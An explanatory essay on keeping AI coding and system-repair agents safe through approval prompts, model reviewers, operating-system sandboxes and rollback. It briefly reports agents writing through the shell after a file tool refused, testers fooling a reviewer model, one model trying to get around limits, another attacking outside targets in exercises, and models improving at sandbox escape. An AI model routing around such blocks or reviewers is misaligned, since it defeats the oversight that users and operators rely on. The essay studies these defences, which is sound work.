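
People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the gap doesn't prove that people catch more dangers in plans. Still, a plan describes what will happen in terms of the user's goal, so a newcomer can judge it.

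### Paying attention every time

A 3% rejection rate means users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless and a careful approver would accept them too, so neither figure proves that people are careless.

The test in which developers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better evidence. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, which may have made them less careful than on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic review the default. But neither point readily explains why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

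In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

Among the 203 developers in the other survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. A survey can't establish the cause, but this one gives little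 reason to think that warning people about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer unwanted actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked.

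In the job of 200 commands, each with a 0.001 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful command was about 18%. An approver who catches half of the harmful commands cuts the chance per command to 0.0005 and the chance for the whole job to about 9.5%. The table applies the same calculation to the catch rates from Anthropic's test.

| Share of harmful commands caught | Chance that at least one gets through |
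|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 5% (developers after 50 or more prompts) | 17.3% |
| 13.6% (all developers in the test) | 15.9% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 9.5% |
| 89% (Claude Code's automatic reviewer) | 2.2% |

The commands in the test were clearly dangerous, so both people and models would probably catch a smaller share of the subtle mistakes that occur in ordinary work.

Assistants can protect people's attention by asking for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running commands in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. This is an improvement only if the sandbox makes it safe to run those commands without approval.

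### Models as approvers

Another way is to have a model handle most approvals. Claude Code, a major coding agent, does this in auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that interactive sessions on every plan start in this mode from version 2.1.283. By default, users therefore no longer approve each command themselves.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review. For most other actions, including shell commands, a separate model decides whether to allow them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, which could contain injected text. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or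 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick check that errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it let through 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful ones let through to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

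OpenAI's equivalent in Codex is Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review refused seven of them, and only three ended with a question to the user.

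An independent test of auto mode had much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" when other people had similar jobs. The table compares their results with the vendors' own.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
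|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: real actions by Anthropic's staff and their agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code: the commands shown to the 1,053 developers | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code: ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Codex: synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests |
| Codex: synthetic injection attacks | 0.7% | 0.9% of real requests |

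The rates depend so much on the test that they can't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 harmful actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and ran their test before Anthropic's improvements of August 2026. But people do make vague requests about their computers, and "clean up my old files" is ambiguous in the same way as the examples in that test. The table entry for the test also leaves out file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. With those included, 81.0% of the harmful actions went ahead.

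Clearer rules can reduce both missed hazards and needless interruptions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested reviewers called decision models, which return a probability for each question and write no text. One of them, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3% of hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions when given a one-sentence definition of each rule. When given examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, it caught 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. Beno works for a company that makes such a reviewer, and the tests used synthetic tool calls, so performance in real use may be lower. The finding about wording is still useful for Red Hat, which plans to let administrators write their own gatekeeper policies.

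Neither vendor presents its reviewer as sufficient alone. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

A second model is most useful if its errors are independent of the first model's, but research suggests they often aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Even a different type of model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), decision models and ordinary language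 models made many of the same mistakes when grading work. None of these studies tested the approval of commands, but the same problem may well occur there, because models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same false beliefs.

Errors that models share are a greater problem for approval because the reviewer sees only commands that another model has already judged reasonable. The model that recommended the untraceable driver options in Duffy's Wi-Fi test, gpt-oss:20b, is also one of the three that RHEL Lightspeed lists as tested gatekeepers. A gatekeeper that also treated these options as real would have no basis for rejecting a script that used them.

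Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of harmful commands in a test, but in real use half of the harmful commands come from beliefs it shares with the agent, and it catches none of these. It then catches 44.5% overall, and the chance that a 200-command job does harm rises from 2.2% to about 10.5%.

Anthropic's test suggests that people and models can also have trouble with the same commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The developers caught only six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones auto mode blocked. Adding a person after auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

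A reviewer from a different developer should reduce the overlap somewhat. Giving the reviewer facts that the agent didn't have is probably more effective, because they can expose a false belief that both models hold. Caper does this with its trial run. Anthropic has also begun telling its reviewer whether a project contains unsaved work before a Git command that could discard it.

### Saving people for the decisions that matter

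Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In August 2026, after a year of running it in production, its engineers published *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026). They argue that requiring approval for every meaningful action defeats the purpose of an agent, because a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". They consider human review right for irreversible actions with serious consequences. For other actions, they assume the agent will eventually do something wrong and try to make its environment safe enough for it to act without asking.

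Their argument is strongest for a company whose agent handles faults day and night. It is weaker for a single repair such as the inode case, where Smith had to click "Allow" only once, because a person can read a single prompt.

Requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse fits the evidence on attention, and it works for laptops as well as servers. Turning off Wi-Fi power saving is easy to reverse, so it may not need a prompt if the software has saved the old setting. Deleting 12.5 million files with no backup does need one. The prompt should name the folder and state that nobody can recover the files, because the owner can then decide without reading the script.

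## Limits enforced by the operating system

An operating system can block a command even if everyone has approved it. If an assistant's process doesn't have permission to write to a folder, its commands to write there will fail, whether they are mistaken or malicious. Programmers confined ordinary software this way long before there were AI agents. *Containment* (Krzyzanowski, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, gives two reasons to confine a program: an attacker can take it over, and it may have been untrustworthy from the start. Both apply to an AI agent, which can follow injected instructions and can also go wrong on its own.

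### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

If a user tells an agent not to change the server configuration, that instruction becomes part of the model's input and makes a forbidden tool call less likely. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, a more explicit ban on internet use almost ended GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets. But the internet connection stayed open, so only the model's compliance with the ban prevented further attacks.

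The operating system enforces permissions regardless of the model's output. To write to a disk, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a *system call*, and the kernel checks the request against the rights of the process that made it. The check doesn't use the conversation with the model, so injected text can't alter the result. It also works the same way late in a long session, when the user's instruction may have dropped out of the model's context.

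A limit enforced by the operating system holds only if the agent can't change the permission. An agent has no firm limit if it reads its list of forbidden folders from a settings file it can edit. Engineers at Microsoft warn that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

### Separate permissions for separate files

Microsoft's announcement of 7 October 2026, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes a coding agent assigned to update a website. The agent needs to read and write the website's repository, the folder that holds its code, and it needs the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to find out how the site runs. It does not need to change that configuration, but it might do so if that seemed the fastest way to finish, and the change could break the live site.

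The developer can grant each of these permissions separately. In the notation of Microsoft's June preview, with invented folder names, the policy might look like this:

```
filesystem: {
  readwritePaths: ["/work/website", "/tmp/agent"],
  readonlyPaths:  ["/work/server-config", "/usr"]
},
network: { allowOutbound: false }
```

The agent can edit the website and use a temporary folder for its builds. It can read the server configuration and run the programs in `/usr`, where Linux keeps most installed software, but it can't change either. The policy doesn't list the developer's photographs, so the agent can't even open them.

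The network line is there because server configuration often contains passwords, and an agent that can read them and also reach the internet could leak them. If the build has to download packages, the developer must allow at least one destination, and the agent could send the passwords there.

This agent has write access under the working definition of a read-only assistant, because it can change files, but it can only read the server configuration. People can therefore choose between read-only and write access for each folder, service and network address instead of for the whole machine. For the Wi-Fi repair, an assistant needs to read the logs and the state of the network card and to write in one configuration folder, but it doesn't need access to the owner's documents.

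### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is software that developers build into their agents to enforce such a policy. The developer lists the files and network destinations that a job requires. When the agent has code to run, the developer's program passes it to MXC along with the list. MXC starts the code in a *container*, an isolated environment, and translates the list into whatever controls the operating system offers. The list stays outside the container, so the code can't grant itself more access.

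Microsoft introduced MXC, which offers two forms of isolation, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026). *Process isolation* runs code in the user's own environment but blocks files and network addresses outside the policy. It adds little delay, so it suits a coding agent that runs tests repeatedly. *Session isolation* gives the agent its own Windows session and user account. The agent can't see the user's desktop or clipboard, or type into the user's windows, and Windows can attribute the agent's activity to that account. Microsoft recommends session isolation for long jobs that run alongside the user's work.

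The June version was an early preview. Microsoft warned in the project's README that some of the policies it generated were too permissive, and that nobody should treat any of them as a security boundary yet. On Windows, the preview could send traffic through a proxy but could not yet block outgoing connections or filter them by host. In June, a Windows developer could therefore have protected the server configuration from changes, but could not have relied on the last line of the policy above.

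MXC became generally available on 7 October. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support it, and Claude Code among those that will. The release can deny all outgoing connections, as an example in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) shows. The same article advises developers to test the rules on the systems they will use, because MXC's mechanisms vary by system and don't all support the same limits. It also points out that general availability is not a security certification. Microsoft's opinion of MXC has plainly changed since June, but outsiders have had little time to look for vulnerabilities in the finished version.

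The protection also depends on what the developer puts inside the container, which can be the code the model writes, a single tool or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which the agent runs in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. The developer can keep using the agent as before, but any tool left outside a container still has the user's full rights.

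### The earlier agent workspace

Microsoft had already tried a coarser kind of isolation in Windows. The *agent workspace* gives each agent its own account and a separate Windows session, much as session isolation does. It is part of the 2025 preview that came with the warning about malicious documents, and it stays off until an administrator turns it on for all users of the computer.

In the first preview, an agent that needed personal files got read and write access to the six folders, from Documents to Videos, whenever the setting was on. Microsoft later added a consent prompt and a settings page for each agent, offering "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". An agent's account can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open, and by default it can run any program installed for all users.

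Each choice applies to all six folders and to both reading and writing. A user therefore can't use the settings page to let an agent tidy Downloads but only read the invoices in Documents. An MXC policy could allow this by listing Downloads as read-write and Documents as read-only.

The workspace does have one advantage over an MXC policy, which is that it lets users decide about their own files, and they can understand "Never allow" without knowing what a path is. The developer or an administrator writes the policy, and the user may never see it.

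### Isolation on Linux

On Linux, the June preview of MXC enforced such policies with existing tools. By default it used Bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the files. Codex relies on the kernel's own features, Landlock and seccomp, according to Origin, which examined MXC's source code and compared it with other sandboxes. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to some files, and every program it starts inherits the restriction. Seccomp lets a process give up some kinds of system call.

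Where possible, Red Hat's linux-mcp-server isolates the model's scripts with `systemd-run`. This command asks systemd, the service supervisor, to start a program as a temporary service. The administrator can then apply to one script the same limits that systemd can place on a web server. For example, an administrator could run the Wi-Fi repair like this:

```
sudo systemd-run --pipe --wait \
  -p ProtectSystem=strict \
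  -p ReadWritePaths=/etc/NetworkManager/conf.d \
  -p ProtectHome=yes \
  -p PrivateNetwork=yes \
  sed -i 's/3/2/' \
  /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d/default-wifi-powersave-on.conf
```

`ProtectSystem=strict` makes almost the whole filesystem read-only for this process, and `ReadWritePaths` exempts the configuration folder. The remaining two limits hide the users' personal folders and cut off the network. Other options cap memory and processor time, which would stop a disk survey from slowing down a busy server.

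The process still runs on the real machine, so it can repair the real Wi-Fi, but it also shares the kernel and other services with everything else. NetworkManager has to restart after the edit, and a script with root's rights can use systemd to restart it. The same script could use systemd to start a new process with none of these limits. The options above therefore protect well against a wrong path, but much less against hostile code running as root. Running the script under an ordinary account would prevent it from starting such a process, but also from editing root's file.

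Canonical distributes its models as snap packages. A snap in *strict* confinement starts with access to little beyond its own files and gains more through named permissions, which Canonical calls *interfaces*. The `log-observe` interface lets a snap read system logs, and `network-manager` lets it change network settings through the NetworkManager service. An assistant with only `log-observe` could diagnose many Wi-Fi faults but could not alter a connection. Some snaps instead use *classic* confinement, which gives them the same access as any other program the user runs, so packaging an assistant as a snap does not by itself restrict its access.

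A Linux container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a *hypervisor* separates it from the host. According to Origin, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a list of network addresses it may reach.

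| Form of isolation | What it restricts | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| MXC process isolation | Files and network addresses outside the policy | The kernel and the user's session |
| MXC session isolation | The same, plus the user's desktop, clipboard and input | The kernel |
| `systemd-run` | Whatever the caller sets, such as paths, network or memory | The kernel, other services and all files left open |
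| Strict snap | Files, devices and services outside its interfaces | The kernel and the services behind those interfaces |
| Linux container | Its view of files, processes and the network | The kernel and any folders the user connects |
| Virtual machine | Everything on the host that the user hasn't connected | The hardware and any folders the user connects |

The forms near the bottom of the table generally separate the assistant more completely from the machine, which makes them less useful for repairing it. An assistant in a virtual machine normally sees a simulated network card, so it can't find out why the real one keeps dropping its connection. This doesn't matter for a coding agent, which needs only a copy of the project. But an assistant that repairs the operating system needs some access to the host, and how safe this is depends on how narrow that access is.

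### When only one tool checks

A strict rule is of little use if it covers only one way of doing something. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When an agent's file-editing tool blocked a write to a file, the write went through the shell instead.

Suppose the website agent's developer had used such a rule to protect the server configuration instead of a container:

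1. The model asks the file-editing tool to change a setting in the server configuration.
2. The tool compares the path with its list of protected folders and refuses.
3. The model, still trying to finish the job, writes a shell command that makes the same change.
4. The shell tool has no such list, so it passes the command to the kernel.
5. The kernel finds that the process belongs to the developer, who is allowed to edit the file, and makes the change.

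Copying the list into the shell tool wouldn't solve this, because a program that the shell starts can open a file that the command doesn't name. OpenCode's Plan mode has the same weakness, because it removes the file-editing tool but keeps the shell. The check belongs in the kernel, because all file access goes through it. A sandbox around the whole agent puts the check there.

The experiment was part of a much larger comparison between agents and operating systems. Li and colleagues argue that an agent already does the work of an operating system because it manages files, processes and network connections, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps information between sessions. They therefore took 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks and searched product documentation, source code and earlier research for each one's equivalent in agents.

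Of the 116 mechanisms, 11 had a full match, 65 (56%) were missing, and 40 were weaker, altered or new. Where a function existed, its protection counted as a match only if it was verifiable, tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, and rules written in a prompt meet none of these conditions.

Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as limits on how much of a resource one task may use, or a way to cancel a half-finished group of changes. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions. Operating system designers expected that a program might be hostile and added defences over five decades, while agent designers treated the model as cooperative and built most of the same functions into agents in about three years.

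The "ring 0" in the title is the most privileged level of a processor, where the kernel runs. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, which keeps a faulty one from taking over the machine. The metaphor is somewhat exaggerated, because an agent runs in ring 3 like any other program and can't edit root's files without root's rights. Li and colleagues mean that an agent has no privilege levels inside it. The user's request, a web page and a downloaded extension all go into the same model, and whatever the model produces runs with all the agent's rights.

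The count of 65 is also not a count of security holes, because it depends on a list written for a different kind of system, and the host can supply some of the missing mechanisms itself, as systemd does with memory limits. The 13 experiments Li and colleagues ran are stronger evidence. They covered 25 mechanisms whose enforcement could not be settled from documentation. The results matched the analysis for 16, refined it for seven and overturned it for two, which turned out to have some protection. The experiments tested whether each boundary holds, not how often an attack would succeed.

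When an agent starts a second agent, the second inherits the first's permissions, even if its only job is to read an untrusted web page. A background task may also keep running after an agent reports stopping it. A sandbox around the whole agent limits what the second agent and the leftover process can access, but doesn't fix either problem.

### What a boundary leaves open

A policy can be broader than the task. The Wi-Fi repair changes one file, but `sed -i` needs write access to the whole folder because it creates a new file there and replaces the old one with it. The newcomer's 80-line script, which edits every configuration file in that folder, would therefore do as much damage under the `systemd-run` limits above as without them. People also widen policies on purpose. A developer whose agent has failed four times for lack of some permission may well give it access to the whole home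 folder.

One remedy is to start with a narrow policy and widen it on request. According to Millward, agents that use MXC will be able to explain which permission stopped a task and, where the system supports it, ask the user or an administrator for it. This brings back approval prompts, which users may stop reading carefully. But the agent can ask once per task instead of once per command, and "This agent wants to change your server configuration" is far easier to judge than a script. A clear way to ask may also matter because some models try to get around limits, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's test.

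A developer who writes the policy may ask for more access than most jobs require, because users blame the developer when an agent can't finish a job. In a company, an administrator can overrule the developer, and Microsoft has promised to let administrators manage MXC containers soon through Intune, its service for controlling company computers. Home users have no administrator to do this. Snaps partly address the problem by leaving the final decision to the store and the user rather than the developer or the model. The store that distributes a snap decides which interfaces it gets automatically, and the user has to connect the more sensitive ones.

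Most of the forms of isolation in the table share the host's kernel, so a fault in the kernel can let code escape. Microsoft noted in June that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it plans to offer very small virtual machines, which start faster than ordinary ones, for riskier work. These were still experimental when MXC became generally available, according to CodeReport Global. A careless user can also remove the protection by using MXC's audit mode, which is meant for finding out what a program needs and switches off the sandbox's security while it runs.

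Imperfect isolation is still worth having on a personal computer, because most of the documented losses were accidents. A mistaken deletion command doesn't exploit a kernel flaw, so it fails if the sandbox policy doesn't let the agent change that folder. An ordinary sandbox would probably have saved Guillemot's 700 GB. Someone who lets an agent run code from strangers needs stronger isolation.

Harm within the permitted area is the hardest to prevent. The website agent is allowed to edit the repository, so it can also delete the code or add a few lines that copy customers' card numbers once the site is live. If it writes a Git hook in the repository, it can cause damage outside the container too, because the hook will run with the developer's full rights the next time the developer uses Git there. A local boundary also has no effect on what the agent does through an online account. If the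 agent has a password that can delete a cloud database, it may be able to delete the database with a single request that the policy allows.

Developers can reduce these risks by giving the agent a disposable copy of the repository, reviewing its changes before merging them, and issuing it credentials that permit only what the job requires. The disposable copy works well for code because developers already work on copies and have tools for comparing them. It works less well for an agent that sorts family photographs or changes system settings. Such an agent usually works on the originals, so the owner needs a way to restore them if it makes a mistake.

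## Undoing what an assistant changed

An owner who can reverse any change in a few seconds has much less reason to fear an assistant's mistakes. A wrong edit to the Wi-Fi settings would be a brief annoyance, and the assistant could work without asking for approval at every step. This argument for write access holds only if someone notices the error, the software saved the earlier state, and nothing has left the machine.

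Any method of undoing a change can fail. In the public reports of damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, while the rest noticed later or not at all. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds the condition that whoever undoes the change must be able to restore the old state without another person's help. A log of a setting's old value is little use to someone without permission to change the setting.

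### Three ways to keep the earlier state

A *snapshot* saves the state of the files before the assistant acts:

1. Just before a command runs, the filesystem notes which parts of the disk hold the current files. A *copy-on-write* filesystem copies nothing at this point, so the snapshot takes little time or space.
2. The command changes the real files. The filesystem writes the new data elsewhere on the disk and leaves the old data alone.
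3. If someone finds a mistake, the filesystem goes back to the old data.

*Staging* keeps the changes away from the real files until someone accepts them:

1. The command runs as usual, but the software stores its changes in a separate area. The assistant sees the files as if they had changed.
2. The user looks through a list of the changes.
3. The software applies them to the real files or throws them away.

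A *transaction* leaves the decision to software:

1. The software saves the earlier state.
2. It runs one command or a group of commands.
3. It applies a test, such as whether every command reported success.
4. If the test passes, it *commits* the changes, which makes them permanent. Otherwise it restores the earlier state.

With a snapshot, a user can undo a mistake whenever they notice it, as long as the software hasn't deleted the snapshot, but the damage remains until they do. Staging protects the real files, but programs outside the staging area can't use the changes until the user accepts them. In the Wi-Fi repair, NetworkManager would still read the old configuration file, so the user would have to accept the change before finding out whether it worked.

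An undo feature may also miss some of an assistant's changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with a command that undoes its last file operation. The command relies on a log that records only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so it can't undo changes made by shell commands. OpenDev therefore also saves a copy of the project in a hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files.

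### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that combines staging with snapshots. It sits on top of the machine's ordinary filesystem, and the agent's commands can reach files only through it. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the real file unchanged, stores the result separately and adds an entry to a journal. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to commit those changes. The agent can't commit its own changes.

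YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. In some older filesystems, such as ZFS, going back deletes all changes made after that snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS records the return in its journal and keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

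Once an agent has read a password, staging can't undo that. YoloFS therefore asks the user for permission before certain reads, by default those in the user's home folder.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In one task, a program meant to check code style deleted two source files, and the agent identified the deletion as unusual and undid it.

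In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and took them for a normal part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent accepted this as ordinary deployment. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but the test did not measure whether users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice there than in a project with thousands of files.

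On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced interruptions from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 by using its sandbox, so reversible changes are not the only way to keep interruptions that low.

### Restoring files and running programs together

Restoring a program's files doesn't change what the running program holds in memory. If an assistant turns off Wi-Fi power saving, restarts NetworkManager and then restores the old configuration file, NetworkManager keeps using the new setting until it reloads the file.

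Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain why a partial restoration can go wrong in either direction. If only the files go back, a running program remembers contents that are no longer on the disk. If only the program goes back, it resumes with files that have changed since. The researchers compared several ways of saving and restoring an agent's environment:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
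|---|---|---|---|---|
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot (Linux storage) | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker snapshot (virtual machine) | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine for agents) | 840 ms | 644 ms | Yes | Yes |
| E2B (virtual machine for agents) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |

A Firecracker snapshot includes the virtual machine's memory but not its disk, which needs a separate snapshot. DeltaBox is faster than the virtual machines because it saves only what has changed. In the researchers' tests, one step by an agent changed an average of 12.2% of a program's memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program, from which it can start a new copy almost immediately. It saves while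 the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the agent loses no time.

This speed matters most for agents that try many solutions and keep returning to a saved state, for example during training. On a laptop, ten saves at E2B's speed would add about 11 seconds to a repair, which most people would accept. The greater obstacle is that DeltaBox restores only the task's own files and programs inside a virtual machine, while an operating-system assistant repairs the rest of the system.

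### When a damaging command reports success

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, treats each command as a transaction. The sandbox runs commands listed as harmless and blocks those listed as destructive. For any other command, it copies the project folder, runs the command and checks the *exit code*, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. If the command failed, the sandbox restores the folder from the copy; otherwise it deletes the copy.

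Yan made 20 attempts in each of four categories, and all 80 went as intended. Harmless commands ran, forbidden ones did not, failed changes were undone, and valid changes stayed.

Yan puts the overhead at 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation, but the two figures are inconsistent. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds on average, up from 4.69, which is an increase of 39%. Most of the delay came from copying a 250 MB folder. At the same speed, copying the 700 GB that Guillemot lost would take about 85 minutes before every command. A copy-on-write snapshot would avoid most of this, and the test machine's storage already supported one.

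The test in Yan's sandbox is a worse problem than the delay. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, as does every command in the newcomer's 80-line Wi-Fi script, so the sandbox would keep the damage and delete the only copy of the earlier state.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a more informative test in STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS scores the fault's severity to decide whether to keep or undo a group of actions. An assistant repairing Wi-Fi could similarly count dropped connections, but the count would not detect other damage, such as the loss of the owner's photographs, even if the connection became stable.

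### A ten-step repair

Suppose a laptop has stopped making its online backups. The assistant takes a snapshot of the whole disk and then works through ten steps:

1. It reads the backup program's log.
2. It checks the free disk space.
3. It deletes the program's temporary files.
4. It moves the program's index to a folder with more room.
5. It enters the new location in the program's configuration file.
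6. It asks the backup company for a new access key, which cancels the old one.
7. It writes the new key into the configuration file.
8. It restarts the backup service.
9. It deletes a folder that looks like the old index but contains the owner's scanned receipts.
10. It checks the result and discovers the mistake.

The owner has been writing a letter since step 4. When the owner hears about the receipts, they tell the assistant to undo everything, and it restores the snapshot.

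| Item | State after the rollback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned receipts | Back in their folder | Restored |
| Temporary files, index and configuration file | As they were at the start | Restored |
| Backup service | Still using the settings it loaded in step 8 | Restored only after another restart |
| Access key | The old key is in the file, but the company has cancelled it | Not restored |
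| Letter | As it was before step 4 | Wrongly discarded |

The laptop is now in a state it was never in before. Its configuration file contains a key that no longer works, and the rollback has erased the working key. The owner has also lost the letter, which the assistant never touched.

A snapshot before every step would have been much better, because going back to the moment before step 9 would have recovered the receipts, kept the new key and lost only the last few sentences of the letter. Staging would have protected the whole letter, because only the owner's edits go to the real disk. But the restart in step 8 would then have loaded the old settings.

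Tests confirm that restoring a full snapshot is a poor way to undo a change when somebody has kept working. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether software could reverse one change and keep a later, legitimate one, and restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks. Waghmare and Sufi tried undoing an agent's edit to a text file that had since been edited again. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. They also tried a *three-way merge*, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

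Staging has a similar problem when the user and the agent change the same file, because accepting the agent's version could overwrite the user's. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the original file has changed since the agent began. If so, it marks the agent's change as out of date and leaves it for the agent or a reviewer to reconcile.

The rollback can also lead to a duplicate request at step 6 if the assistant restarts with no memory of its earlier one. Many services detect repeated requests by a reference number, which works only if the number stays the same. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. In all 10 trials in which the software restored the agent to a point before a transfer, the agent wrote a new request with a new number, and the bank accepted it as another transfer. Another 10 trials without a restoration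 produced no duplicates.

An assistant that repeats an action after a rollback might create a second access key, which would probably be harmless, or send a second payment, which would not. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that changing the order of operations doesn't solve this. Software that marks a payment as done before sending it may skip the payment after a crash, and software that marks it afterwards may send it twice. The record of what the assistant sent has to survive the rollback. If the assistant can't tell whether a request succeeded, it should get evidence from the service before trying again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this approach with blind retrying.

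### Compensating for effects elsewhere

Restoring the laptop can't change the backup company's records, so the assistant has to take a further step, called a *compensating action*, to repair the situation. The idea comes from 1980s database research, where a long job made of small transactions is called a *saga*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that each transaction has a matching operation that can undo its effects. For example, if the assistant has rented a cloud server, the matching operation shuts the server down.

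For step 6, the assistant could request another new key and put it in the restored configuration file. Backups would work again, but the old key would stay cancelled, and any other computer that used it would still be locked out. Compensation often leaves a difference like this, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Undoing a change also requires preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which every tool has one part that saves whatever a reversal would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. For example, the tool copies a database's contents before deleting it. Payments and outgoing emails can't be reversed, so the system marks them as unrecoverable and holds them until earlier work is final.

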